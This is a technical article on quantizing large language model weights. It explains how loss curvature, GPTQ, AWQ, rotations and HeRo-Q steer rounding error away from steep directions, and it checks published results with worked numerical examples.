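Ten steps also give little information about the flat directions. The estimate for nearly all the eigenvalues was 0.0145 on WikiText and 0.000001 on news text. With the largest eigenvalue around 82,000, 32-bit rounding errors alone could explain the difference. The damage expected from random error depends on the trace, and over 70 billion directions the first value would add about a billion to it, while the second would add only about 80,000.

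Suppose the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues of the smaller model followed a power law, falling with rank i as i^−0.96 from the first to the last. The steepest 1% of directions would then account for about 69% of the trace, and the average eigenvalue would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest. An error entirely in the steepest direction would therefore raise the loss almost 6 million times as much as a random error of the same length. With an exponent of 0.65, the steepest 1% would account for only 20% of the trace, so most of the loss increase from random error would come from directions that are individually quite flat.

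Under the i^−0.96 law, the damage from random errors of equal length would typically vary by only about 6%. It varied much more in the made-up model of the previous section, where a single direction dominated. If real spectra follow this law, a large gap in damage between two quantizers with the same error size must come from errors that are not random. The calculation is only a guide, because the measured spectrum departs from a single power law among its steepest directions.

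### Where the steep directions come from

In the models that Meterez and colleagues trained with small and medium batches, the steepest directions formed a separate group, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. These directions lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. The pattern vanished in the model trained with the largest batches, which the researchers attribute to the way their optimizer rescales each weight. Quantizers commonly leave the unembedding layer at 16 bits, in which case rounding adds no error to it. The remaining directions were spread across the layer types roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

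Within a layer, much of the unevenness arises because an error in a weight changes the layer's output more when that weight multiplies large inputs. The diagonal entry of XᵀX for an input channel is the sum of its squared values, so a channel with values 20 times as large as usual has an entry 400 times as large. Granziol cites a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, in language models with more than 6 billion weights, a handful of channels reach up to 20 times the typical size. If 6 of a layer's 4,096 input channels were 20 times as large as the rest, they would account for 37% of the trace of XᵀX. With rounding errors of equal size across the layer, 0.15% of its weights would then cause over a third of the expected squared error in its output.

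Unevenness on the input side extends beyond a few outlier channels. Liu, Paquette and Sous found in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that the spectrum of a transformer's hidden activations also follows a power law, with an exponent below 1 that rises from layer to layer. The gradients had uneven spectra too, but became more uniform as they passed back towards the input. The output-side matrix that XᵀX leaves out is therefore also uneven, to a degree that varies by layer.

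Curvature also varies with the type of weight. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, analysed the attention layer, which lets a model combine information from different tokens. In a small untrained transformer, the Hessian entries for the query weights, which help determine which tokens the layer draws on, differed widely in size from those for the value weights, which determine what information it takes from them.

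Steep directions also depend on the model's input. When Granziol fed random tokens to a trained model, the spectrum had no outliers. On real news text, it had several, and its eigenvalues decayed roughly as a power law. A calibration sample unlike the text a model will later process can therefore give a misleading estimate of the curvature.

Although XᵀX is only a substitute, its unevenness has a measurable effect on quantization. *XOR-Trellis* (Que, Elkayam et al., 2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B to about 2 bits with a method that chooses the values of many weights in sequence. The baseline already used XᵀX to compensate for earlier errors, but counted all remaining errors equally. Weighting those errors by the curvature as well would have changed nothing if XᵀX were equally steep in every direction. Instead, it lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.69 to 8.00, which is a 0.083-nat reduction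 in loss.

### Super weights

In an extreme case, a model can depend on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports one such weight in an early layer of Llama-7B. Setting it to zero raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tasks to chance. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. This weight produces a huge activation in one channel, which later layers carry forward. Restoring that activation after removing the weight recovered only part of the lost quality, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

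Setting a weight to zero is a much larger change than rounding normally makes, so this experiment does not measure the Hessian at the trained weights. Quantization can do harm by clipping the super weight or by using a grid so coarse that the weight rounds to zero. Stretching the grid to avoid clipping it increases the rounding error of neighbouring weights, as with any outlier. Yu and colleagues instead stored the super weight separately at high precision and clipped the other outliers, which let round-to-nearest work with much larger groups of weights than before.

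## Can the error be moved into flat directions?

Round-to-nearest produces the shortest possible error on a given grid, so the error from any other method on the same grid is at least as long. If direction matters, a method should be able to lower the loss by choosing a longer error that points in a flatter direction. GPTQ, the most widely used alternative to round-to-nearest, does this.

### GPTQ step by step

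Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, minimize the layer output error one layer at a time. Each row of a weight matrix produces one output, so the rows can be treated separately. They all multiply the same inputs, so they share one layer-input Hessian, XᵀX. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the calibration data through the model, record the layer's inputs X and compute XᵀX.
2. Add a small constant to every diagonal entry (damping) and invert the result.
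3. Round the first column of weights to the nearest grid values.
4. Adjust all the columns not yet rounded to offset the error in that column.
5. Move to the next column and repeat until none is left.

If rounding changes the weight in column j by e_j, the correction to the weight in column k of the same row is

correction = e_j × P(k, j) / P(j, j)

where P is the inverse of the Hessian for column j and the columns after it.

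An earlier method chose the order of quantization separately for each row, always taking next the weight that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well in large layers. They suggest this is because the earlier method leaves the weights that are hardest to quantize until the end, when few others remain to compensate for them. With a fixed order, all rows can share the same inverse, which cuts the computation for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer by a factor of about 4,096. This let them quantize a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one GPU.

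### Two weights

Suppose two weights in the same row have the Hessian H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The large off-diagonal entry means their inputs tend to rise and fall together. The loss is steep when the weights move together (eigenvalue 1.9) and nearly flat when they move in opposite directions (eigenvalue 0.1).

Rounding shifts the first weight by +0.3, which alone raises the loss by ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. GPTQ's formula then shifts the second weight by −0.27, which reduces the loss increase to 0.00855. The squared length of the error rises from 0.09 to 0.163, but the alignment score falls from 0.53, the chance value for this Hessian, to 0.055. A shift of −0.3 would put the error entirely in the flat direction, but the loss increase would be slightly larger, at 0.009, because the error would be longer.

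The second weight must then be rounded, and no weight is left to compensate for its error. If the grid is the whole numbers and the original weights are 0.7 and 0.6, round-to-nearest rounds both to 1. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 1, but it lowers the second to 0.33 before rounding it, so the second weight becomes 0.

| Stage | Errors | Squared length | Estimated loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
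| First weight rounded, second unchanged | +0.3, 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| First weight rounded, second adjusted | +0.3, −0.27 | 0.163 | 0.00855 |
| Both rounded to nearest | +0.3, +0.4 | 0.25 | 0.233 |
| Both rounded with GPTQ | +0.3, −0.6 | 0.45 | 0.063 |

GPTQ's final error has nearly twice the squared length of the round-to-nearest error but raises the loss only about a quarter as much. GPTQ's correction changes the result only when it moves a weight past a rounding boundary. If the second weight had been 0.3 instead of 0.6, both methods would have rounded it to 0.

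This pair of weights is a favourable case. *KRONQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected Hessian-weighted error is proportional to the trace of the Hessian for round-to-nearest, and to a smaller sum for GPTQ, in which each weight counts only for the curvature that later weights cannot offset. Here the first weight counts for 0.19 instead of 1, because the second input predicts 81% of the variance of the first, and the last weight counts in full. The sum is 1.19 instead of 2, so over many such pairs GPTQ would cut the average Hessian-weighted error by about 40% and raise the average squared length of the error by the same proportion.

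Better step sizes can move more of the error into flat directions. Birnick and Saab (2026), in *WaterKron and FlipFlop Hessian*, analyse a form of GPTQ that gives each column its own step, with finer steps for columns whose errors later columns cannot offset. It stores the results in a variable-length code, so finer columns can use more bits. When the grid is fine, their equations imply that the mean squared error along each eigenvector is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. In the two-weight case, the flat direction would receive 19 times as much squared error as the steep one, and the two would contribute equally to the loss. Some error must remain in the steep direction, because removing it would require even more error elsewhere. Birnick and Saab note that this theory assumes high precision, whereas practical quantizers use few bits.

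Tests on whole models are consistent with this account. *REAL-Q* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with one scale per row, after applying the same rotation for each method. On WikiText-2, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.161 with round-to-nearest and 0.050 with GPTQ. The loss increases, calculated from the perplexities, were 0.20 and 0.054 nats. If the two methods used the same step sizes, GPTQ's weight error was at least as large in norm as round-to-nearest's but increased the loss only about a quarter as much.

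### Damping and directions that only look flat

GPTQ's corrections depend on how well its Hessian, which is estimated from calibration data, matches new text. If the two inputs in the example were uncorrelated on new text, the true Hessian would have zeros off the diagonal. The adjusted error (+0.3, −0.27) would then increase the loss by 0.081, compared with 0.045 without the correction, because GPTQ would have moved error into a direction that was flat only in the calibration data.

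Damping limits this risk. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian penalizes the squared length of the error, so no direction counts as completely flat. Frantar and colleagues add 1% of the average diagonal entry, which shrinks the correction in the example from −0.270 to −0.267. With very heavy damping, the corrections disappear and GPTQ becomes round-to-nearest.

The immediate reason for damping was numerical. Rounding errors in the repeated calculation of the inverse could give it negative eigenvalues, and GPTQ then made large corrections in the wrong directions. This almost always happened in at least a few layers of models with more than a few billion weights. Damping was enough for smaller models, but larger ones also needed the Cholesky decomposition, a more stable way to compute the inverse.

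Ordinary damping penalizes every direction equally. In *CMPQ*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead add curvature in the directions where quantizing earlier layers has disturbed a layer's inputs. On Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, their method reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 23, compared with 114 for GPTQ. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they chose the damping strength by perplexity on the same test, and their method also searches for the best clipping range, which standard GPTQ does not necessarily do.

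### Scaling sensitive channels

Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It multiplies a column of weights by a factor s and divides the matching input channel by s, which leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding. After rounding, the error in the original weights is smaller by a factor of s on average, as long as scaling up the weights doesn't increase the quantization step size.

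In the first section's group of eight weights with a step of 0.010, rounding changes 0.034 to 0.030, an error of −0.004. Doubling the weight first gives 0.068, which rounds to 0.070 and becomes 0.035 when halved, so the error is only +0.001. Multiplying the weight by four instead would make it the largest in the group and nearly double the step for the other seven.

*Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2025) describes AWQ as weighting input channels by the diagonal of XᵀX, so it ignores correlations between inputs. In the two-weight example, both diagonal entries are 1, so AWQ weights the two channels equally, although GPTQ can cut the expected Hessian-weighted error by 40%. If the Hessian instead has 1.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, AWQ can shift error from the first weight to the second, but GPTQ makes no corrections.

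In the tests by Pan and colleagues, 3-bit copies of Qwen3-4B had a perplexity of 10.12 with GPTQ and 10.86 with AWQ, against 7.90 for the original. At 2 bits both methods failed, with perplexities of 329 and about 74,000.

### What a rotation can change

A rotation replaces the weights with mixtures of weights before rounding. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, then

XWᵀ = (XQ)(WQ)ᵀ

so the layer computes the same outputs from rotated inputs and rotated weights. Only the rounding is different.

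The most obvious benefit of rotation is a smaller step. The first section's group of eight weights, which had an outlier of 0.420, needed a step of 0.060. Multiplying the group by the standard 8 × 8 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 divided by √8, spreads the outlier over all eight values. The largest is then 0.216 and the step is 0.031. After rounding, the total squared error falls from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 4.4. Rotating the weights back does not change the length of the error, so the gain in this example comes from a smaller error, which mean squared error would detect.

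Rotating the weights changes the Hessian from H to QᵀHQ, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvectors rotate with the weights, and the steep directions stay as steep as before. The trace also stays the same, so a random error of a given length causes the same expected increase in loss with or without the rotation.

Rotation does change how the eigenvectors lie relative to the individual weights, and this affects GPTQ. GPTQ can make no corrections with the diagonal Hessian whose entries are 1.9 and 0.1. Rotating that Hessian by 45 degrees produces the matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The eigenvalues are unchanged, and round-to-nearest causes the same expected loss increase at a given step size, but GPTQ can now reduce that increase by 40%. This is because the rotation mixes the steep and flat directions, so changing one weight can offset the error in the other.

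Researchers call this property incoherence. A Hessian is incoherent when none of its unit-length eigenvectors has a large entry, so every steep direction involves many weights. An eigenvector's largest entry is 1 when its direction coincides with a single weight, and reaches its minimum of 1/√n when the direction is spread evenly over n weights. Chee and colleagues introduced this idea to quantization in QuIP and proved a bound on the layer output error that tightens as incoherence improves. Tseng and colleagues found that random Hadamard rotations also lowered the corresponding sum of curvatures in real layers.

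Later methods differ mainly in how they choose and apply the rotation. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), QuIP# uses random Hadamard matrices, QuaRot merges Hadamard matrices into neighbouring weights to remove outliers from the activations, and SpinQuant learns the rotation from data. Spreading out the outliers helps less in 4-bit formats with unevenly spaced values. In one such format, MXFP4, rotating across the whole layer does serious harm, while rotating within small blocks helps.

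The effect also varies by model. Lee and colleagues quantized models to 2 bits with rotations on both the input and output sides of each layer. When they removed the input-side rotation, perplexity rose from 8.19 to 180 on LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 11.92 to 14.55 on LLaMA-3-8B. We cannot tell from these results how much of the benefit came from smaller steps and how much from better corrections.

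### Why some outputs matter more

GPTQ, AWQ and most rotation methods use the identity matrix for the output side of the curvature, which treats errors in all outputs as equally important. But later layers may amplify an error in one output, while the same error in another has no effect. Lee and colleagues measured the mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to each output in the attention layers of LLaMA-2-13B and found that it varied by orders of magnitude. Birnick and Saab's *FastKron* (2026) avoids the identity simplification.

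XᵀX is also the same for the query, key and value weights of an attention layer, because all three matrices receive the same inputs. Finding how differently they affect the loss requires information from later in the model.

Replacing the identity matrix with a better output-side matrix does not by itself improve GPTQ, because Lee and colleagues prove that the output-side matrix cancels out of the correction formula. Once GPTQ has rounded a whole column, the errors in that column can no longer change, and the best way to offset them does not depend on how much each output matters. Four methods use information from the final loss in other ways.

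**OAC** (Edalati, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) replaces XᵀX with the average of GᵀG over the calibration samples, where G is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy with respect to a layer's weights for one sample. Inputs then count more when the loss is sensitive to the layer's output. To save memory, OAC sums the matrices for all rows and uses the same total for each row, so its corrections still do not distinguish between outputs.

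**YAQA**, Tseng and colleagues' method, keeps separate matrices for the input and output sides. It rounds the weights within a column one at a time, so weights in other rows and later columns can offset each error. It tries to minimize the KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is lowest at the original weights, so the gradient term is exactly zero there even if the model was not fully trained.

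**KronQ**, from Lee and colleagues, keeps GPTQ's corrections unchanged. It uses the output-side matrix to rescale the rows before rotating and rounding them, so that sensitive outputs receive smaller errors. It also uses this matrix to decide which layers should get more bits. In a 2-bit copy of LLaMA-2-7B, using 3 bits for the layer type that KronQ ranked first lowered perplexity from 8.19 to 7.21. A ranking based only on XᵀX put a different type first, and using 3 bits for that type instead lowered perplexity to 7.40. Both versions averaged 2.17 bits.

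**REAL-Q** measures the error at the output of a whole transformer block, which contains several layers, and weights it by a Fisher matrix computed from the model's final predictions. It rounds weights in a GPTQ-style procedure and, after every 128 columns, takes a gradient step on the weights not yet rounded to reduce this error.

### Do better curvature estimates reduce the damage?

If the curvature explanation is right, a more accurate Hessian should produce a better model at the same precision. Tseng and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing YAQA with LDLQ, which is equivalent to GPTQ. Both methods used a standard 4-bit integer grid and random rotations, with no further training. Replacing LDLQ with YAQA reduced the KL divergence on WikiText-2 from 0.038 to 0.028 and perplexity from 6.76 to 6.71, compared with 6.50 for the original model. Average accuracy on five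 tasks rose from 68.0% to 69.1%.

Both methods used the same type of grid, so this gain came from choosing different grid values for the same weights, not from a finer grid. That is fairly strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters. It is less direct evidence about steep directions, because KL divergence does not measure how much of the error lay along them.

Birnick and Saab varied only the Hessian approximation. They quantized Llama-3.2-1B to an average of 2 bits per weight, without rotations or further training, and calibrated every version on the same 256 text sequences. In the table, the Frobenius approximation minimizes the total squared difference between its entries and those of the full curvature matrix. The FlipFlop approximation minimizes the extra damage that Birnick and Saab's theory predicts from using an inexact matrix. Both start from the identity matrix and improve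 the two sides in turn.

| Hessian approximation | KL divergence, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantized model | 0 | 9.8 |
| Input side only | 1.60 | 49.3 |
| Input and output sides estimated independently | 0.98 | 26.3 |
| Frobenius, one round | 0.91 | 24.4 |
| Frobenius, two rounds | 1.09 | 29.4 |
| FlipFlop, one round | 0.83 | 22.6 |
| FlipFlop, two rounds | 0.76 | 21.0 |

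The best version cut the loss increase from 1.62 to 0.76 nats, so output-side curvature is clearly useful. But the Hessian in this method determines the step sizes as well as the corrections, so part of the gain may come from giving sensitive rows and columns smaller errors rather than from making errors offset each other. Both keep error out of steep directions, but only the second requires correlated errors. The second-order estimate may also be inaccurate for loss increases this large.

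The Frobenius results show that adding information can also make the model worse. A second round did so, and on models with 8 billion weights this approximation did clearly worse than using the input side alone. One likely reason is that it fits the largest entries best, so it can underestimate curvature in moderately steep directions, and the quantizer then moves error into them. YAQA uses the same kind of fit and beat GPTQ on an 8-billion-weight model, but Tseng and colleagues estimated their matrices from far more text, up to 64,000 sequences.

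The gains are also uneven across models. Edalati and colleagues applied OAC to LLaMA-2-7B at 2.09 bits and kept the rest of an existing method, SpQR, unchanged. Perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 11.09 to 9.48. On LLaMA-30B it did not improve: it was 6.31 with OAC and 6.29 without. The larger model lost less from quantization, which may have left less room for improvement.

Other parts of these methods account for some of their reported advantage. KronQ's perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B rises from 8.19 to 10.18 without a component that corrects for changes in a layer's inputs, which is about the same as YAQA's perplexity of 10.07 to 10.20. REAL-Q had a KL divergence of 0.034 on Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, compared with 0.050 for GPTQ, but it also adds repeated gradient steps. When Zhang, Li and colleagues took those steps every 512 columns instead of every 128 on Qwen3-4B, the divergence rose from 0.054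 to 0.066.

The REAL-Q paper also compares the gradients of several error measures with the true gradient of the KL divergence while quantizing Qwen3-0.6B. The cosine similarity was close to zero for layer output error and consistently higher for REAL-Q's measure. Yet GPTQ, which minimizes layer output error, does far less damage than round-to-nearest. A measure can therefore help a quantizer avoid much of the damage even if it is a poor guide to the best next change in the weights.

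## Does rounding error fall on the steep directions?

GPTQ and its successors lower the loss by steering error away from steep directions. Their results don't show where rounding error falls without this steering. If the unsteered error has an alignment score well above chance, it raises the loss more than its size alone would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues designed HeRo-Q to address this problem, which they call the "low-error, high-loss" phenomenon. They report alignment scores for three quantized copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

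### Scaling and rotating before rounding

HeRo-Q changes the coordinates in which a quantizer rounds. In each layer, it multiplies the weights of each input channel by that channel's diagonal entry in XᵀX, raised to the power α/2. As in AWQ, this reduces the errors in weights that multiply large inputs. With α = 0.3, if a channel's entry is 400 times the typical value, its weights are multiplied by about 2.5 and its entry drops to 66 times the typical value in the new coordinates. HeRo-Q then rotates the scaled weights and, by default, rounds them with GPTQ. It learns the rotation by gradient descent, tries values of α from 0 to 0.8, and keeps the combination with the lowest layer output error.

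The table gives the results with 3-bit weights. The middle method combines SmoothQuant, which scales channels by the size of their activations and weights, with SpinQuant's learned rotation. Length, squared length and eᵀHe are relative to GPTQ. The loss increases are calculated from the perplexities, using the unquantized model's perplexity of 6.41 as the baseline.

| Method | Length of e | Squared length | eᵀHe | Alignment score | Perplexity | Loss increase (nats) | Relative loss increase |
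|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 20.13 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| SmoothQuant + SpinQuant | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 8.80 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| HeRo-Q | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 8.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The squared length of the rounding error is a third smaller with HeRo-Q than with GPTQ, but the loss increase is four fifths smaller. Curvature-weighted error, eᵀHe, predicts this drop much better but still underestimates it. The discrepancy comes from the GPTQ model, whose loss increase of 1.14 nats is probably too large for a second-order estimate. Between the two better models, eᵀHe falls by 37%, squared length by 15% and the loss increase by 29%, so eᵀHe overestimates the drop there.

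These results are weaker evidence than they look. H is the layer-input Hessian, so eᵀHe summed over a layer's rows is the layer's output error, which HeRo-Q minimizes when it chooses its scaling and rotation. A low value therefore shows only that the search worked. The drop in loss is more informative, but it was measured on one model with three methods, and ranking the methods by error length gives the same order.

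Zhang and colleagues also show that the largest eigenvalue falls in every layer after the transform. That alone is weak evidence that rounding will increase the loss less, because eigenvalues depend on the coordinates. Multiplying every weight by 10 before rounding would cut every eigenvalue by a factor of 100, but the squared error of the scaled weights would grow by the same factor, so the loss would not change.

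### Are the scores above chance?

Zhang and colleagues give no chance value for their alignment scores, but measurements on a similar model allow a rough estimate. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective rank of XᵀX, roughly the number of directions that share the curvature, in four layers of LLaMA-3-8B. It ranged from 1.3 to 15.9 out of 4,096. The trace is at most the effective rank times the largest eigenvalue, so the chance value is at most 15.9 / 4,096, or about 0.004.

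That bound may be slightly too low. Wang and colleagues also list the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and these ratios are too small to be consistent with such low effective ranks if the figures cover all 4,096 eigenvalues, so they probably cover only the largest ones. Even if every omitted eigenvalue were as large as the smallest one included, the chance value would be at most 0.007.

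GPTQ's score of 0.36 would then be about 50 times chance, and HeRo-Q's 0.13 nearly 20 times. GPTQ's result is hard to believe, because the method is designed to keep error out of the steep directions of XᵀX. Wang and colleagues model GPTQ's error much as Birnick and Saab do, with a variance inversely proportional to the curvature in each direction. In the earlier two-weight example, this model gives a score of 0.10, well below the chance value of 0.53.

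The scores also don't quite follow from the other columns. If H is the same for all three methods, the score should be proportional to eᵀHe divided by the squared length of e. That gives 0.21 for SmoothQuant plus SpinQuant, which matches the reported score, but 0.16 for HeRo-Q, where the reported score is 0.13. Zhang and colleagues aggregate the score layer by layer, which may explain the gap. The comparison between methods seems more trustworthy than the absolute values.

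GPTQ can still put error in steep directions if its calibration data misses them. Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, studied models that run the same layers over their own output several times. In one of them, Huginn-3.5B, a layer with 10,560 input dimensions had only 43 eigenvalues of XᵀX above a thousandth of the largest on the first pass, compared with 335 over 32 passes. GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest on five of nine looped models when calibrated on the first pass alone, but better on all nine when XᵀX was summed over all passes. More text did not make up for leaving out the later passes, since going from 50 prompts to 1,000 added no directions on the first pass.

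### Checking HeRo-Q's figures

Some of the other numbers in the HeRo-Q paper cannot be right. For Llama-3.2-1B with 3-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the AWQ row gives perplexities of 12.23 on WikiText-2 and 23.97 on C4, and scores of 40.23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 26.44% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An appendix table gives the same four numbers for AWQ with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. If the 3-bit row were correct, AWQ would beat HeRo-Q at 3 bits, with a perplexity of 12.23 against 14.05. The row is almost certainly a copying error. For Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights, the main table also gives AWQ the same four results for 16-bit and 8-bit activations.

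HeRo-Q's component test is not reliable evidence that scaling and rotation work better together, because its baselines and those in the main 4-bit results evidently come from different settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the component test gives a perplexity of 6.75 for GPTQ, 6.72 with only scaling added, 6.69 with only rotation added and 6.43 with both. Scaling alone removes 9% of the loss increase and rotation alone removes 17%, but together they remove 94%. The main results also give 6.43 for HeRo-Q, but they give 6.65 for GPTQ and 6.46 for SpinQuant's rotation alone.

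HeRo-Q's 4-bit result is also unusually good. Its perplexity of 6.43 corresponds to a loss increase of 0.003 nats, about a tenth of the increase with YAQA on the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

None of these problems directly affects the three rows with alignment scores, whose GPTQ and HeRo-Q perplexities agree with the main results. But the choice of calibration text matters when the differences between methods are this small. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated HeRo-Q on WikiText-2 instead of C4, its 3-bit perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 8.02 to 7.69. This reduces the loss by 0.04 nats, nearly half of HeRo-Q's lead over SmoothQuant plus SpinQuant.

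### Why rounding error is not random noise

Rounding the same weights on the same grid always gives the same error, and that error has structure that random noise lacks.

Quantization rounds the smallest weights to zero. If a row of 4,096 weights follows a bell curve and shares one scale, this happens to nearly half of them on a 3-bit grid and about a fifth on a 4-bit grid. The error on each of these weights is its original value with the sign flipped, so if the weights tend to lie along steep directions, this part of the error does too.

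Shared scales make errors large in some groups and small in others. Suppose a row has two groups, and one has ten times the curvature and ten times the squared error of the other. The curvature-weighted error is then 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 units, compared with 60.5 if the same total squared error were split equally. If the larger error falls on the flatter group instead, the total is 20. Shared scales can therefore raise or lower the curvature-weighted error, depending on whether large weights tend to multiply large inputs.

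Rounding also acts on each weight separately, so without clipping, a weight's squared error is at most s²/4, three times the average. If the steepest direction is a single input channel out of 4,096, that channel can receive at most about 0.07% of the squared error when the other channels have average errors. This limit doesn't apply when a steep direction combines many weights, because errors with matching signs can then add up, as they did when Nagel and colleagues rounded every weight up. But in round-to-nearest, the sign of each error depends on which grid point is closer to the weight, not on the signs of the other errors.

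### How random is it in practice?

Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, provide an indirect test. They measure a layer's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average squared size of its output divided by that of the output error. For weight quantization with B bits and little clipping, they derive

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 12 × (2^B − 1)² × C × A

The concentration C is the squared length of the weights divided by the squared range of the grid, summed over rows. It is low when a few outliers stretch the grid. In our group of eight weights, the outlier of 0.420 lowers C from 0.60 to 0.26. The noise grows 36-fold, but the outlier also adds to the signal, so C falls only by a factor of 2.3.

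A is the alignment between weights and activations:

A = average of ‖Wx‖² / (‖W‖² × average of ‖x‖²)

Unlike the alignment score, which describes the error, A describes the original weights. It is high when they point in the directions in which the inputs are large. If XᵀX is the earlier two-weight Hessian, [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], a row with weights (1, 1) has A = 0.95, and a row with weights (1, −1) has A = 0.05. Random error of a given size adds the same noise to both outputs, but the second output has only a nineteenth of the signal.

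The derivation assumes that rounding errors are uncorrelated and have variance step²/12. The noise then depends on the input's average squared length but not its direction, so the alignment score equals its chance value. If real rounding error were larger along the steep directions of XᵀX, the measured signal-to-noise ratio would be lower than predicted.

Rounding error mostly did not fall on the steep directions in the models tested. Federici and colleagues compared measured and predicted ratios for every linear layer of Llama-3.2-1B, and of Qwen3-8B with Hadamard rotations, and found close agreement for almost all layers. The exception in the Llama model was a layer with a huge activation on the first token, and that layer was easier to quantize than predicted. They quantized activations as well as weights, so the best evidence on weights comes from the runs with 4-bit weights and 8-bit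 activations, where weight error should dominate. An alignment score 50 times chance would lower the ratio in those runs by 17 decibels, which would be obvious. At 4 bits, ordinary rounding error therefore looks close to random within a layer. The test does not cover 3-bit weights or the curvature that XᵀX leaves out.

The measured values of A also limit how much harm deleting small weights can do. If an error shrank every weight by the same proportion, its alignment score would be A × n times the chance value, where n is the number of inputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, A averaged about 0.0012 even after Federici and colleagues applied a transform to raise it. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the score would therefore be only about 2.5 times chance.

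Their transform stretches the coordinates so that weights and activations vary in the same directions, then applies a Hadamard rotation. A rotation alone cannot change A. The ideal stretch requires a full matrix, which is too slow to run, so they apply the stretch in blocks of 128 channels. Unquantized Llama-3-8B averaged 73.4% on six tasks. With round-to-nearest and 4 bits for both weights and activations, it averaged 67.8% with the block transform and 60.6% with QuaRot's rotation.

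Stretching also affects the alignment score. Error that is random in stretched coordinates is not random in the original ones, because less of it falls where the inputs are large. HeRo-Q's scaling has the same effect, so it would push the score below chance even if the error started out random. Its lower score is therefore not evidence that ordinary rounding error favours steep directions.

### Swapping rounding error for artificial noise

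Researchers can also test the role of direction by replacing rounding error with artificial noise of the same length. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, using two BLOOM and two LLaMA models with up to 13 billion weights. They added noise to both weights and activations, matched its length in each matrix to that of 8-bit rounding error, and measured how often the models correctly predicted the last word of a passage.

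Gaussian noise, uniform noise and noise of constant size with random signs all did about the same damage. Real rounding error of equal length did about as much damage as the noise on BLOOM and considerably less on LLaMA. One possible reason rounding did no more harm than noise is that round-to-nearest changes a very small value by at most its own size, whereas random noise can change it by several times that and reverse its sign.

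The damage depended on which values received the noise. Noise proportional to each value's size did the least damage in all four models, and noise concentrated on the smallest values almost completely destroyed performance. In our group of eight weights, rounding leaves the 0.420 outlier unchanged. Proportional noise with the same length as the rounding error would change every weight by about 11%, and 96% of its squared length would fall on the outlier.

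Gong and colleagues conclude that large values tolerate more error than small ones, but their clipping test shows that this tolerance is limited. Clipping fewer than 0.1% of values, all of them large, did far more damage than ordinary noise. They also perturbed weights and activations together, so the matched-noise results can't be attributed to weights alone.

They did apply the idea to weights alone, by taking the cube root of each weight before 4-bit rounding and cubing the result, which makes the grid denser near zero. On C4, this reduced LLaMA-7B's loss increase from 0.17 to 0.07 nats. But most weights are small, so a denser grid near zero probably also reduces the mean squared error, and this may account for as much of the gain as moving error away from the steep directions.

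Li compared Gaussian noise with rounding, both applied only to the weights of the Huginn layer where GPTQ's calibration had gone wrong. The noise left 89.3% of the model's top predictions unchanged, while 4-bit rounding with one scale per row left 10.5%. However, Li had matched the noise to the output error of a finer rounding with groups of 128, so the rounding error was probably larger than the noise as well as differently structured.

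*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies language models that look up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. It added errors of equal length to these vectors, either along the 16 directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most or along the 16 it amplifies least. Errors in the most amplified directions changed the memory's output 1.6 times as much, but the KL divergence from the original predictions was 8% lower. The layer-level account does not predict this result. A direction that is steep for one layer's output can be slightly flatter than others for the model as a whole.

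## How does rounding error change as it passes through the layers?

A layer's rounding error affects the loss only through the layers after it. In a transformer, each token has a list of activations called its hidden state, which passes from block to block. Each block computes an update from the hidden state and adds it to that state. Once rounding in an early block changes the hidden state, every later block receives a slightly wrong input, and its update can enlarge the error or partly undo it.

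*Quantization Error Propagation* (Arai and Ichikawa, 2025) shows that when rounding errors are small, the error in a network's final activations is a sum with one contribution from each layer. Each contribution is the error that layer's rounding adds to its output, multiplied by the slopes of all the layers after it. If two layers contribute +0.3 and −0.2 to the same final activation, the squared error is 0.01, because the squares add up to 0.13 and the cross term, 2 × 0.3 × (−0.2), subtracts 0.12. If both contributions were positive, the squared error would be 0.25.

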